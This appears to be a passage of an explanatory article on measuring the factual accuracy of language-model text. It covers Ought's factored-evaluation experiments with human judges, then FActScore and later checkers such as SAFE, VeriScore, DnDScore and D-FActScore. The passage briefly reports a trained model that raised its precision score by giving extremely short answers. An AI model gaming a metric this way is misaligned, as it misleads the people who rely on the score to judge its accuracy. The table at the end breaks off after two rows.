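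The judges also disagreed widely about the same step when given the same evidence. Ought had expected to need several people per step to correct for occasional mistakes, much as it had planned to use voting in the album game. But voting works best on mistakes that people make independently, and does little about a tendency most of them share, such as believing what they read. Ought suspected that participants found the task unclear, and suggested that a later experiment might begin with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

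The judgments still contained some information. Taking the 25th percentile, Ought found ten trees in which the weakest step scored below 25%, and nine of those had false claims. If the ten low scores had fallen on the 49 trees at random, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time, although nobody had set the 25% threshold in advance. When several judges thought a step was very weak, they were usually right, but this happened with only nine of the 25 false claims.

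The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters more for the factored cognition hypothesis. A depth-1 argument has one step, so each judge evaluates all of it. Only at depth 2 did Ought divide the judging among people who saw different parts. Accuracy rose from 33 correct verdicts out of 51 at depth 1 to 34 out of 49 at depth 2. That difference is far too small to be meaningful, and Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths differed.

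Depth 2 even had some advantages. The experts were supposed to write claims that suited a depth-2 argument, and some depth-2 judges could read more text than any depth-1 judge, who saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttal. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn something from short quotes from a review they haven't read, but it provides no evidence that splitting the argument into steps helped them. Ought also didn't give one judge the whole depth-2 argument, so the experiment can't show whether splitting it did any harm.

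### Why judges accepted false claims and rejected true ones

To find out what had gone wrong, Ought went through the errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the judges had accepted and 12 true claims that they had rejected. (Its accuracy figure for the same settings implies eight false claims and not nine. Ought did not explain the difference.)

In eight of the nine accepted falsehoods, the judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. For example, the claim about the film and China asserts that the reviewer was glad, that the gladness was about the film's worldwide distribution, and that the political statement was the welcome part. The subclaims cover everything except the political part. Readers tend to check whether the evidence they are given fits a claim, and here it all did. A judge who had to find support specifically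 for the political part, as the verifier of an atomic fact does, would have been more likely to notice that there was none.

Eight of the nine also had complicated individual steps, and seven had both problems. Ought acknowledged that factored cognition is supposed to make each step easy, and that many of its steps weren't. Judges had to weigh evidence against rebuttals and consider the fine points of a claim's wording. Some of the poor results may therefore have come from the experts not dividing their arguments far enough, rather than from the division itself.

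Other judges saw a quote that was misleading without its context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and called the film "a movie about slumming brats". Both quotes could describe teenagers, but the reviewer was using "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature adults in their twenties. The full review makes this fairly clear. For example, it mentions that one of them has graduated from college.

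Ought put the problem in terms of probability. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* a short quote and *t* the whole review. Then the quote makes the claim look likely, but the review explains the quote away:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The honest response to a misleading quote is to quote the part of the review that shows why it misleads. But a rebuttal could be only 200 characters long, while a review could run to 5,000. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the relevant remarks were scattered through the review, and no single quote would have been enough. Irony and figurative language made this worse, because the literal reading often seemed more plausible out of context.

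This failure fits the explanation that search made the difference. A judge who could search the review for the characters' ages or schooling might have found the college graduate within a minute. The judges on the China argument, however, had everything they needed to see the gap in step 5, so their failure suggests a lack of ability, or at least of care.

Indirect evidence was the most common problem among the rejected true claims, contributing to six of the 12 rejections. A reviewer may make a film sound innovative by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without ever calling it innovative. In one review, a long paragraph describes the small miseries of a decent woman named Ruth, who looks after an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a jerk in a pickup truck, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. Readers can tell from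 the whole paragraph that the reviewer likes the film, but they would learn little about its quality from any single sentence.

Access to search would not have helped here, because the evidence was the combined effect of many sentences, and a judge who saw only a few of them missed most of it. These six cases are the experiment's best support for the explanation based on the structure of the task, but that support is weaker than their number suggests. Ought lists another fault for five of the six trees, such as a badly worded claim or an overly specific subclaim, so only one true claim failed solely because its evidence was indirect. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

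Eight of the 21 apparent errors may not have been errors. The answer key was the opinion of the expert who wrote the claim, and Ought later decided that three of the nine accepted claims marked false were not necessarily false. It also found the truth of five of the 12 rejected claims marked true to be ambiguous. Atomic fact-checkers can run into this problem too, but people disagree less about the year a book came out than about what a critic was implying.

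### The repairs Ought proposed

Ought thought that most of these failures could be fixed. To stop judges from accepting false claims, it proposed letting the rebutting expert explain what was wrong with an argument instead of only quoting the review. The expert in the China example could then have written that nothing in the subclaims concerned the political statement. Each rebuttal could itself be a claim, with its own supporting quotes and rebuttal. Ought also wanted to train judges better and simplify the individual steps. To stop judges from rejecting true claims, it suggested having several people review each claim and argument before any judge saw them.

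Indirect evidence was a harder problem, which Ought called a fundamental limitation of small trees. It expected larger trees to help by giving experts room to discuss a reviewer's tone and emphasis. Ought hoped eventually to show that a tree of depth 5 was more reliable than one of depth 2, and to judge claims about whole collections of books.

Larger trees were also the riskiest proposal. Under a weakest-link rule, every added step gives the judges another chance to reject a true claim, and they were already rejecting at least half of the true claims with about four steps per tree. A larger tree would help only if its steps were easy enough for the judges to make far fewer mistakes on each one. Ought had not tried any of the repairs and said it could not be confident they would work.

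The trees might also have done worse on claims from other sources. Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment wrote the claims, and they stayed close to the text because small trees could not support more ambitious claims. There were also so few participants that many judges saw several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to schedule people on different trees and excluded judgments from anyone who reported knowing too much, but a judge who remembered another step had more context than the design allowed.

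In his June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller hoped to have fairly conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for limited sets of questions. Instead, Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, which started as a tool for forecasters and later became a research assistant based on language models. In October 2020, Ought still listed factored evaluation among "yet unproven approaches" (Ought, 2020). *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) summarised the film-review results for other alignment researchers. Wei Dai then asked whether this was the last word on the subject, since the results seemed inconclusive and the promised experiments had not appeared.

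Ought does not seem to have published any later report on human judges. Its *Updates* page lists none, and Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company, that most of Ought's former staff worked there and that Ought expected to do very little itself for the next few years. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a later experiment with a similar set-up, in which judges who could not see a story heard competitive debaters argue about it using verified quotes. That experiment tested debate, where a judge normally follows the entire exchange, not the division of an argument among judges who each see one step.

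In 2022, Stuhlmüller said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, Ought could not easily tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better, and the findings seemed to depend heavily on the task. He later raised a similar doubt about negative results from debate experiments, asking how much they were due to giving judges so little context and how much to particular choices about how people interacted with the models.

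## FActScore: checking biographies one fact at a time

Min and colleagues designed FActScore, the measure that made atomic fact-checking popular, to find out how much of a long text by a language model is accurate. Ought had struggled to find a task that would test its method fairly, but Min and colleagues picked a task to suit theirs and wrote down the assumptions behind their choice. The models they scored in 2023 are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. Their data on how reliably people and models can check a single fact are still useful, because FActScore also split a judgment into smaller ones, and this worked much better than it had in Ought's experiments.

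### The formula and its assumptions

Earlier researchers often scored one sentence at a time, and some counted a sentence as correct only if everything in it was right. But ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues give an example of two texts that would both score zero under this rule, although the source supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10% in the other.

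FActScore therefore counts facts. Let *y* be a text, *A* the list of atomic facts in it and *C* the source, such as Wikipedia. The score of the text is

f(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) × Σ 1[*C* supports *a*]

where the sum runs over every fact *a* in *A*, and the bracket is worth 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a language model *M* is the average of f(*y*) over a set of prompts, leaving out any that the model declined to answer:

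FActScore(*M*) = E[ f(*y*) | *M* responds ]

Every text has the same weight in this average, so a biography with 10 facts counts as much as one with 60.

A true fact that Wikipedia omits counts as unsupported. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched for them elsewhere on the web. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that turned up in Google Books.

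The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact is equally important, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. Biographies also let them compare famous people with obscure ones from many countries and professions. However, the equal weights came from earlier work on summaries and are no more realistic for biographies.

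Wikipedia also contradicts itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from the English edition, used a language model to look for contradictions elsewhere in it, and confirmed 23 by hand. They estimate that at least 3.3% of its facts conflict with another, give or take 1.7 points. The most common contradictions were between numbers, many of which differed by only one, often in a year. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See. Contradictions on this scale would not have changed the order of the systems they scored by hand, which were at least 13 points apart.

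### People check the facts first

Some evidence already suggested that people judge long texts more consistently when they judge them in pieces. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating the same 120 summaries. Three people gave each summary an overall rating, and three people marked each of its clauses as faithful to the original or not. The share of faithful clauses was the score. On a 100-point scale, overall ratings of the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0, compared with 7.8 for clause-based scores. For summaries of science fiction stories, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8.

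Some of this improvement is arithmetic, since averaging many small judgments smooths out individual slips. Yes-or-no questions also leave strict and lenient raters less room to differ than a scale does. But both methods ranked the summarisers the same way, which suggests that the scores did not become more consistent merely by measuring something else.

For FActScore, Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia articles, spread over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They asked three systems for a biography of each person: InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT first split the biographies into facts, and human workers then corrected the results, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

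Another group of workers, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, then searched Wikipedia for each fact and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the biography. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the material so that Min and colleagues could measure agreement.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average facts per text | 26 | 35 | 41 |
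| Agreement between two workers | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

Checking cost about $4 per text. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so $4 paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or less than half a minute per fact in a text of average length. Ought's Mosaic groups needed at least an hour or two for a single reading question.

The workers agreed more often than they would have by chance, even allowing for one label being much more common than the others. Two workers who chose labels at random, in the proportions that actually occurred, would have agreed about 40% of the time on InstructGPT's texts and 55% of the time on PerplexityAI's. Even in biographies, some facts are open to reasonable dispute. About 70% of the workers' disagreements were over debatable cases, and only about a fifth were plain mistakes. For example, they differed over whether Gerhard Fischer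 was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but he patented a metal detector some 50 years after Alexander Graham Bell had invented the device.

Ought's judges had disagreed widely about the same step when given the same evidence. The FActScore workers were also people, and they made their judgments before any model took over as verifier, so more capable language models can't explain why those judgments were so consistent.

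However, the workers had far more context than Ought's judges. They skimmed the whole biography first, saw each fact under the sentence it came from, and could consult any Wikipedia page. The same worker also checked every fact in all three biographies of a person. Their instructions were to read each fact in the context of its sentence. Suppose a text says Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at Sorbonne University. The fact "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" then counts as supported only if she was there when she won the prize, which a worker who saw the fact alone could not know.

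The label "irrelevant" also depended on context. One biography said Ylona Garcia had appeared in a particular television show, but Wikipedia did not support this. The next fact was that the programme is a television show. This fact became irrelevant whether or not it was true, and a worker could see that only by knowing the verdict on the previous fact. Because some facts could not be judged on their own, the workers' agreement doesn't show that people can judge well with a narrow view of the whole.

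Judging by the published percentages, irrelevant facts lowered a score as much as unsupported ones. PerplexityAI lost the most from this because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without its irrelevant facts, it would have scored about 85%. The systems also did far worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

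### Handing the work to models

Having people score every new model would be too expensive, so Min and colleagues automated the whole procedure. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, which go to the verifier without human correction. The person's Wikipedia article is cut into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and a search tool picks the five that seem most relevant to each fact. The verifier, a language model, then gets these passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"

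FActScore tested ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, a small open model, as verifiers. For comparison, each model also judged facts from memory, given only the fact and the question. In another version, a fact had to pass both the verifier and a word test. For the word test, a separate program hid each word of the fact in turn, used Wikipedia's text to estimate how likely that word was, and rejected the fact if the average likelihood was too low.

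The table shows how far each method's estimate of the average score was from the human one, in percentage points:

| Method | InstructGPT's texts | ChatGPT's texts | PerplexityAI's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieval | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieval and word test | 5.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Inst-LLaMA, from memory | 7.1 | 7.8 | 34.7 |
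| Inst-LLaMA, with retrieval | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA, with retrieval and word test | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |

As the search explanation predicts, ChatGPT did much worse without retrieval. Giving it five Wikipedia passages cut its error on InstructGPT's texts from 39.6 points to 5.1. From memory, it accepted about 90% of the facts in ChatGPT's own biographies, although human checkers had found support for only 58%. Min and colleagues suggest that the model had not memorised enough about the subjects of the biographies. Many of them were obscure, and an invented fact about an obscure person can look as plausible as a real one.

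Retrieval alone raised Inst-LLaMA's error on two of the three systems, from 7.1 to 14.1 points on InstructGPT's texts and from 7.8 to 17.1 on ChatGPT's. But its low errors without retrieval were mostly luck. It accepted about half of the facts in both sets, and the human scores were 42.5% and 58.3%, so any method that accepted half would have come close, and random guessing did almost as well. On PerplexityAI's texts, where people accepted 71.5% of the facts, Inst-LLaMA without retrieval was off by 34.7 points.

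With retrieval, Inst-LLaMA accepted too many facts, which is why the word test helped it. For example, it accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. The word test rejected the claim because a passage calls him a Canadian architect.

### How reliable the single verdicts were

Min and colleagues reported an error rate below 2%, but this applies only to the average score, and only when each system is scored with the method that came closest to the human score. That method was Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and the word test for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and retrieval without the word test for PerplexityAI. Someone scoring a new model has no human score to help them choose a method, and the wrong choice could add 5 to 10 points of error. Min and colleagues recommend running both methods and reporting how well their scores correlate.

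The researchers also measured how well each method found the facts that people had marked as not supported. They used F1, which combines the share of these facts that the method catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. F1 is low if either share is low, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | InstructGPT's texts | ChatGPT's texts | PerplexityAI's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every fact | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
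| ChatGPT, from memory | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, with retrieval | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA, from memory | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| Inst-LLaMA, with retrieval | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA, with retrieval and word test | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |

Retrieval helped both verifiers judge single facts from all three systems, including the two where it had made Inst-LLaMA's average worse. ChatGPT with retrieval did best, although Inst-LLaMA with the word test gave better averages for two of the systems. The two measures can disagree because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average.

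The difference between accuracy on average scores and accuracy on single facts is greatest for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with retrieval estimated PerplexityAI's average score to within 0.8 points, but the verifier's F1 on single facts was 65.8. A verifier with that F1 might miss a third of the unsupported facts, and a third of the facts it rejects might be supported. It could be good enough to compare two models but too unreliable to check a particular date in a biography.

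Min and colleagues examined 30 of the wrong verdicts from ChatGPT with retrieval. In 21 of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. In five, the right passage was there but the others distracted the model, which answered correctly when it saw the right passage alone. Two facts made sense only in context, and one error was in the human labels. In the remaining case, the model had the right passage and none of these problems applied, but its verdict was still wrong. Most of the errors therefore came from the passages the verifier was given rather than from misjudging a clear one.

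Better search would not fix all of them. One biography listed *Cleopatra* among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye. No passage contradicts this, so a checker has to read her whole article, and perhaps the film's, and notice that neither mentions the other. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found seven of this sort.

The FActScore paper also tested dividing the verifier's job further. A model turned the fact into a question, answered it without seeing the fact, and then compared its answer with the expected one. To check that Samuel Oboh is an architect, it generated the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and got the answer "Vice President". Both answers are correct, but they don't match, so the method rejected a true fact. The question had left out the detail that needed checking, as some of the subquestions in Mosaic could. With Inst-LLaMA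 and retrieval, this method scored 13 to 22 points lower than asking whether the fact was true or false.

### Reproducing the results with open models

Automation let Min and colleagues score biographies of another 500 people, with one set from each of 12 language models and one written by humans. Having people check all 6,500 texts would have cost about $26,000. The two best automatic methods gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99, and both scored every model well below the human-written biographies.

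InstructGPT and ChatGPT were closed commercial products, which made the results expensive to reproduce. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the procedure so that it could run on open models, and compared four of them with the original human labels. The table shows how many points too high or too low each verifier's average score was:

| Verifier | InstructGPT's texts | ChatGPT's texts | PerplexityAI's texts |
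|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +6.3 | +1.7 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | +2.8 | −1.6 | −9.0 |
| Qwen | +0.3 | −8.6 | −18.9 |
| Olmo | +24.6 | +20.1 | +10.9 |

All four verifiers had retrieval, but Olmo accepted far too many facts while Gemma and Llama 3.1 came fairly close to the human scores, so search alone does not make a good verifier. Olmo was almost as good as Gemma at splitting a text into facts, judging by how closely its facts matched the human-corrected ones, so a model can evidently be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other. All four verifiers ranked the three systems correctly but understated the gap between the weakest and the strongest.

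Lage and Ostermann then rescored ten of the models from 2023, using Olmo to split the texts and Gemma to check them. Their scores correlated at over 0.99 with both sets of original scores, and the order was the same except that one of the original methods had put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4. But the new scores were much lower. GPT-4 got 50%, compared with 73% and 60% from the original methods. A FActScore is therefore only meaningful alongside the names of the models used to split and check the texts.

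The wide differences between the ten models, whose new scores ranged from 9% to 50%, also helped, because rankings are less stable when models score close together. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used FActScore's biography prompts to compare six versions of one model, five of which had extra training meant to make them more accurate. With a verifier that relied on web search, the versions scored between 28% and 35%, apart from one that wrote almost nothing. Checking the same claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead lowered these versions' scores by about 20 points and changed their order.

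The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. This suggests that Wikipedia misses much more than Min and colleagues found when they searched the web for 30 facts. But their human checkers had already been able to look anywhere in Wikipedia, while this automatic check used passages from only one article, so some of the missing support may have been in other articles.

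Agreement between people was also lower in the study by Amatya and colleagues, where two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them. Their sample was probably harder than a typical biography, since it contained equal numbers of claims that the automatic verifier had accepted and rejected, and both researchers thought that 24 of the 300 were not really claims. Even so, the 88% to 96% agreement in FActScore may not hold for atomic facts in general.

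### What the score leaves out

FActScore measures precision, the share of stated facts that have support, and not recall, the share of important facts that the text includes. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it. Checking single facts cannot reveal an omission like this, because it is a property of the whole text.

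A model can therefore raise its score by writing less. Of the six versions that Amatya and colleagues tested, the one with the highest precision had learned to give extremely short answers, averaging 0.6 claims per biography. To guard against this, Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of facts per text and the share of prompts a model declined alongside its score. Later work tries to measure recall directly. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) proposes three ways to find what an answer has left out by comparing it with a set of documents. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also looks for omissions, using facts drawn from retrieved passages, and gives more weight to the important ones.

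FActScore's facts often overlap, so one error can count several times. One worked example that Min and colleagues gave InstructGPT includes these three facts about the astronaut Michael Collins: he was the Command Module Pilot, he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. Magomere and colleagues had three raters assess FActScore's splits without knowing which method had produced them. The raters found that the facts covered the original sentences well but almost always contained repetition.

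It is less clear that the method works outside biographies. Min and colleagues tried it on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers, and the automatic score was 7.4 points too high, an error about as large as some of those on biographies. But ten summaries is a very small sample, and they also consisted largely of facts that a reader can look up. Min and colleagues exclude debatable claims and deliberate deception, where a text may mislead even if every fact in it is true.

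Developers still use the biography prompts, but they have changed the procedure. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 listed the claims in each biography that were relevant to the prompt. Other copies of o3 then browsed the web to check the claims in batches of ten, marking each true, false or unsure. When the models could use the web while writing, GPT-5's reasoning version got 1.0% of its claims wrong and o3 got 5.7% wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with the card. Without the web, the figures were 3.7% and 24.2%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. These figures aren't comparable with the 2023 scores because the verifier and the evidence are different.

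At error rates this low, Wikipedia would no longer be a good enough source on its own, because at least 3.3% of its facts conflict with others. OpenAI also gave its verifier more context. Each copy of o3 received the original prompt and the whole biography, as the human checkers had, while the automatic verifier of 2023 received one fact and five passages.

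## Later fact-checkers: web search, lost context and true facts that mislead

Min and colleagues had a source to check every fact against, because each person in their test had a Wikipedia article. An answer about medieval castles or Germany's economy has no such article. Later fact-checkers used web search instead, which let them check text on almost any subject but also showed how much FActScore had depended on its choice of biographies.

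### Checking each fact with a web search

Wei and colleagues introduced a widely used successor, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), in 2024. As *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a language model splits an answer into atomic facts, rewrites each one to stand alone, and drops any irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, the model writes a search query and reads the Google results, repeating this five times by default, then judges whether the results support the fact.

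Zhao and colleagues use a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty to show why this can help. The biography names the director of one of his films, *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia article doesn't mention the director, so FActScore marks the fact as unsupported, although the film's own article confirms it. If the fact refers only to "the film", the verifier can't identify which film to look up. SAFE first replaces "the film" with the title and then searches the web.

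To compare the two methods, Zhao and colleagues had three people judge 786 facts from biographies, using any source on the internet. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84% of the facts and FActScore on 70%. Some of that gap arises because the comparison counts FActScore as wrong when it rejects a true fact that is missing from the subject's Wikipedia article, although FActScore is only meant to measure support in Wikipedia. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer, compared with 40 seconds and 2 cents for FActScore.

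More searching did not improve the verdicts. Zhao and colleagues' method checks a fact against Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if that fails. It agreed with people on 89% of the facts and took a quarter of SAFE's time. They found that SAFE's five searches often returned the same results, and Google's snippets, usually a sentence or two from each page, often lacked the context needed to judge a fact.

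The step that drops irrelevant facts also dropped relevant ones. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) ran it on five texts and found that it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant. They also point out that Wei and colleagues applied SAFE to 38 topics but tested its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies.

### Claims that search results cannot settle

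Biographies suit fact-by-fact checking unusually well, partly because an error in one fact is only weak evidence of errors in the others. Zhao and colleagues found that an unsupported fact in one of GPT-4o's biographies made the next fact only slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, and they found no significant effect on later facts. When they made the first sentence false, the model wrote the rest about as accurately as before.

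Song and colleagues tried SAFE's method of splitting text into claims on eight kinds of text, including history answers, short stories and online posts about personal disputes. It turned almost everything into claims to check, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that someone could plausibly confirm or refute, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. GPT-4's short stories contained 0.03 such claims per sentence, compared with 2.31 in its continuations of non-fiction books.

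Even the remaining claims were harder to check than facts about people. Claims from GPT-4's answers to general questions averaged 12 words, versus 7 for FActScore's facts, and some could not be shortened without losing meaning. One text stated that a championship victory in 1968 had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A splitter can turn this into two facts, that Norris won and that he has this reputation. Both can be true even if the victory did not strengthen his reputation.

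Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims using the search results. They found 55% supported and fewer than 3% contradicted, and could not settle the other 42%. The researchers then took 15 of the unsettled claims, read the full web pages and searched further, but confirmed only one and found weak evidence against another. No single source could settle some claims, such as that Germany is "maintaining its competitive edge". Ought's judges had a similar problem with critics who conveyed an opinion over a whole paragraph. Such text may therefore get a low score only because the verifier couldn't find evidence.

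*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested fact-checkers on 621 claims from 15 AI-written research reports, in fields including public health and environmental engineering. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly, and three similar methods scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. The published counts imply that about 59% of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have done at least as well as any of these methods. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims, because the evidence was often spread through a scientific paper and no search snippet contained it.

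Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% with the same language model, GPT-4.1. It keeps each sentence whole and reads the entire report to understand what the sentence means. It then finds relevant documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. Both checkers could also search the web, so neither access to search nor the model's general ability explains the difference. However, the comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval, because experts had revised the answer key after reading its verdicts and reasons. It also cost $1.16 per claim.

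People found these claims difficult too. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of them, so most of the specialists' mistakes must have been accepting false claims. Ought's judges had also been too trusting, but they had seen only short quotes, while these specialists had the whole report and could look things up. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and evidence.

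Simple fact-checking still catches some errors in such reports. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports could not be verified from their citations. One report said that a British investigation into Amazon had closed in February 2024, but the government page it cited dated the closure to 3 November. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) concentrates on such errors. Its checker receives the user's question and a whole part of the report, but looks up only the key statements, especially those about numbers, dates, places and people.

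### Facts that lose their context

FActScore could leave "he" in an atomic fact because it checked every fact against the article about that person. A web search needs the name, so *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) used a separate step to rewrite each fact so that it makes sense without the surrounding text.

Replacing pronouns isn't always enough to make a sentence clear on its own. One answer about Canada says that Queen Elizabeth II is also the queen of 15 "other" Commonwealth realms. "Other" means other than Canada, but a reader who sees only this sentence can't know that. Wang and colleagues would rewrite it to say that she is queen of 16 realms including Canada, or of 15 realms other than Canada.

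A rewriter can also add too much context. Each addition might itself be wrong, so a verifier that rejects the longer sentence may be rejecting the addition rather than the original fact. *Molecular Facts* (2024) proposes adding only as much context as is needed to make the fact clear.

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, tackle this by keeping both versions of each fact. One of their examples is a sentence about the actor Liam Neeson, which says that he first gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his starring role in *Schindler's List*, directed by Steven Spielberg. A language model splits the sentence and rewrites the pieces at the same time, producing two matching lists. Three of the pairs are:

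| Fact to check | Version with context |
|---|---|
| He gained recognition in the mid-1990s. | Liam Neeson gained recognition in the mid-1990s. |
| His recognition was for a starring role. | Liam Neeson's recognition was for a starring role. |
| *Schindler's List* is a film. | *Schindler's List* is a film directed by Steven Spielberg. |

The verifier then receives each pair along with passages from Wikipedia. It uses the version on the right to interpret the fact, but judges only the version on the left. In the last pair, the version on the right makes a second claim, about the director. If the biography had named the wrong director, a verifier that saw only the version on the right would reject it, even though *Schindler's List* is a film. DnDScore checks only whether it is a film, and checks the director as a separate fact. The final score is the share of facts that pass, as in FActScore.

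This approach worked as intended for a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The rewriter had added another wrestler's real name. The verifier rejected the rewritten sentence, but when it had both the original and the rewrite, it correctly accepted the fact that Guerrera had begun a wrestling career.

On biographies by 12 language models, the average score was 35.9% when the verifier saw only the plain facts, 47.7% when it saw only the rewritten ones and 51.6% when it saw both. Seeing both changed 17% of the verdicts, nearly always from unsupported to supported. Wanner and colleagues gave examples of improved verdicts but did not compare the new scores with human labels, so some of the increase may come from a verifier that accepts longer inputs too easily. This may have happened in one of their own examples, where the rewriter wrongly described Prince Daniel of Sweden as a sibling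 of Prince Carl Philip, his brother-in-law, and the verifier accepted the sentence.

### Supported facts in a false paragraph

Adding a full name doesn't help if two people share it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a version of the language model Llama for a biography of Dick Hanley. In the resulting paragraph, Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has articles on two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every fact in the paragraph, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100%, but the person it describes never existed.

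Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, shared on average by 4.6 people with Wikipedia articles. For each name, they gave language models five Wikipedia passages, often covering several of these people, and asked for a biography. They scored the biographies with D-FActScore, which adds two steps to FActScore between splitting the text into facts and checking them.

The first added step sorts the facts into groups according to whom they seem to be about. Two facts belong together if a reader who knows nothing except the paragraph might think they describe the same person. All the facts about Hanley go into one group, because nothing in the paragraph suggests that there are two Hanleys. The second added step finds the Wikipedia article that best matches each group. The verifier must then check the whole group against that article alone. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the groups of facts in a text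 *y*, and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the matching articles, the score is

D-FActScore(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) × Σᵢ Σ 1[*C*ᵢ supports *a*]

where the inner sum runs over the facts *a* in group *A*ᵢ, and |*A*| is the number of facts in the whole text. The only difference from FActScore is that a fact can no longer draw support from an article about somebody else. One biography of John Hemming, a historian of the Incas, included details about two other people of that name. It scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

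A paragraph may still describe several people if it makes clear that they are different. ChatGPT usually did this, covering an average of 2.3 people in 2.2 distinguishable biographies. Llama covered 1.7 people but nearly always wrote as if there were only one. The table gives the scores for 100 paragraphs from each of three models, first from human checkers and then from an automatic version:

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
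|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% |
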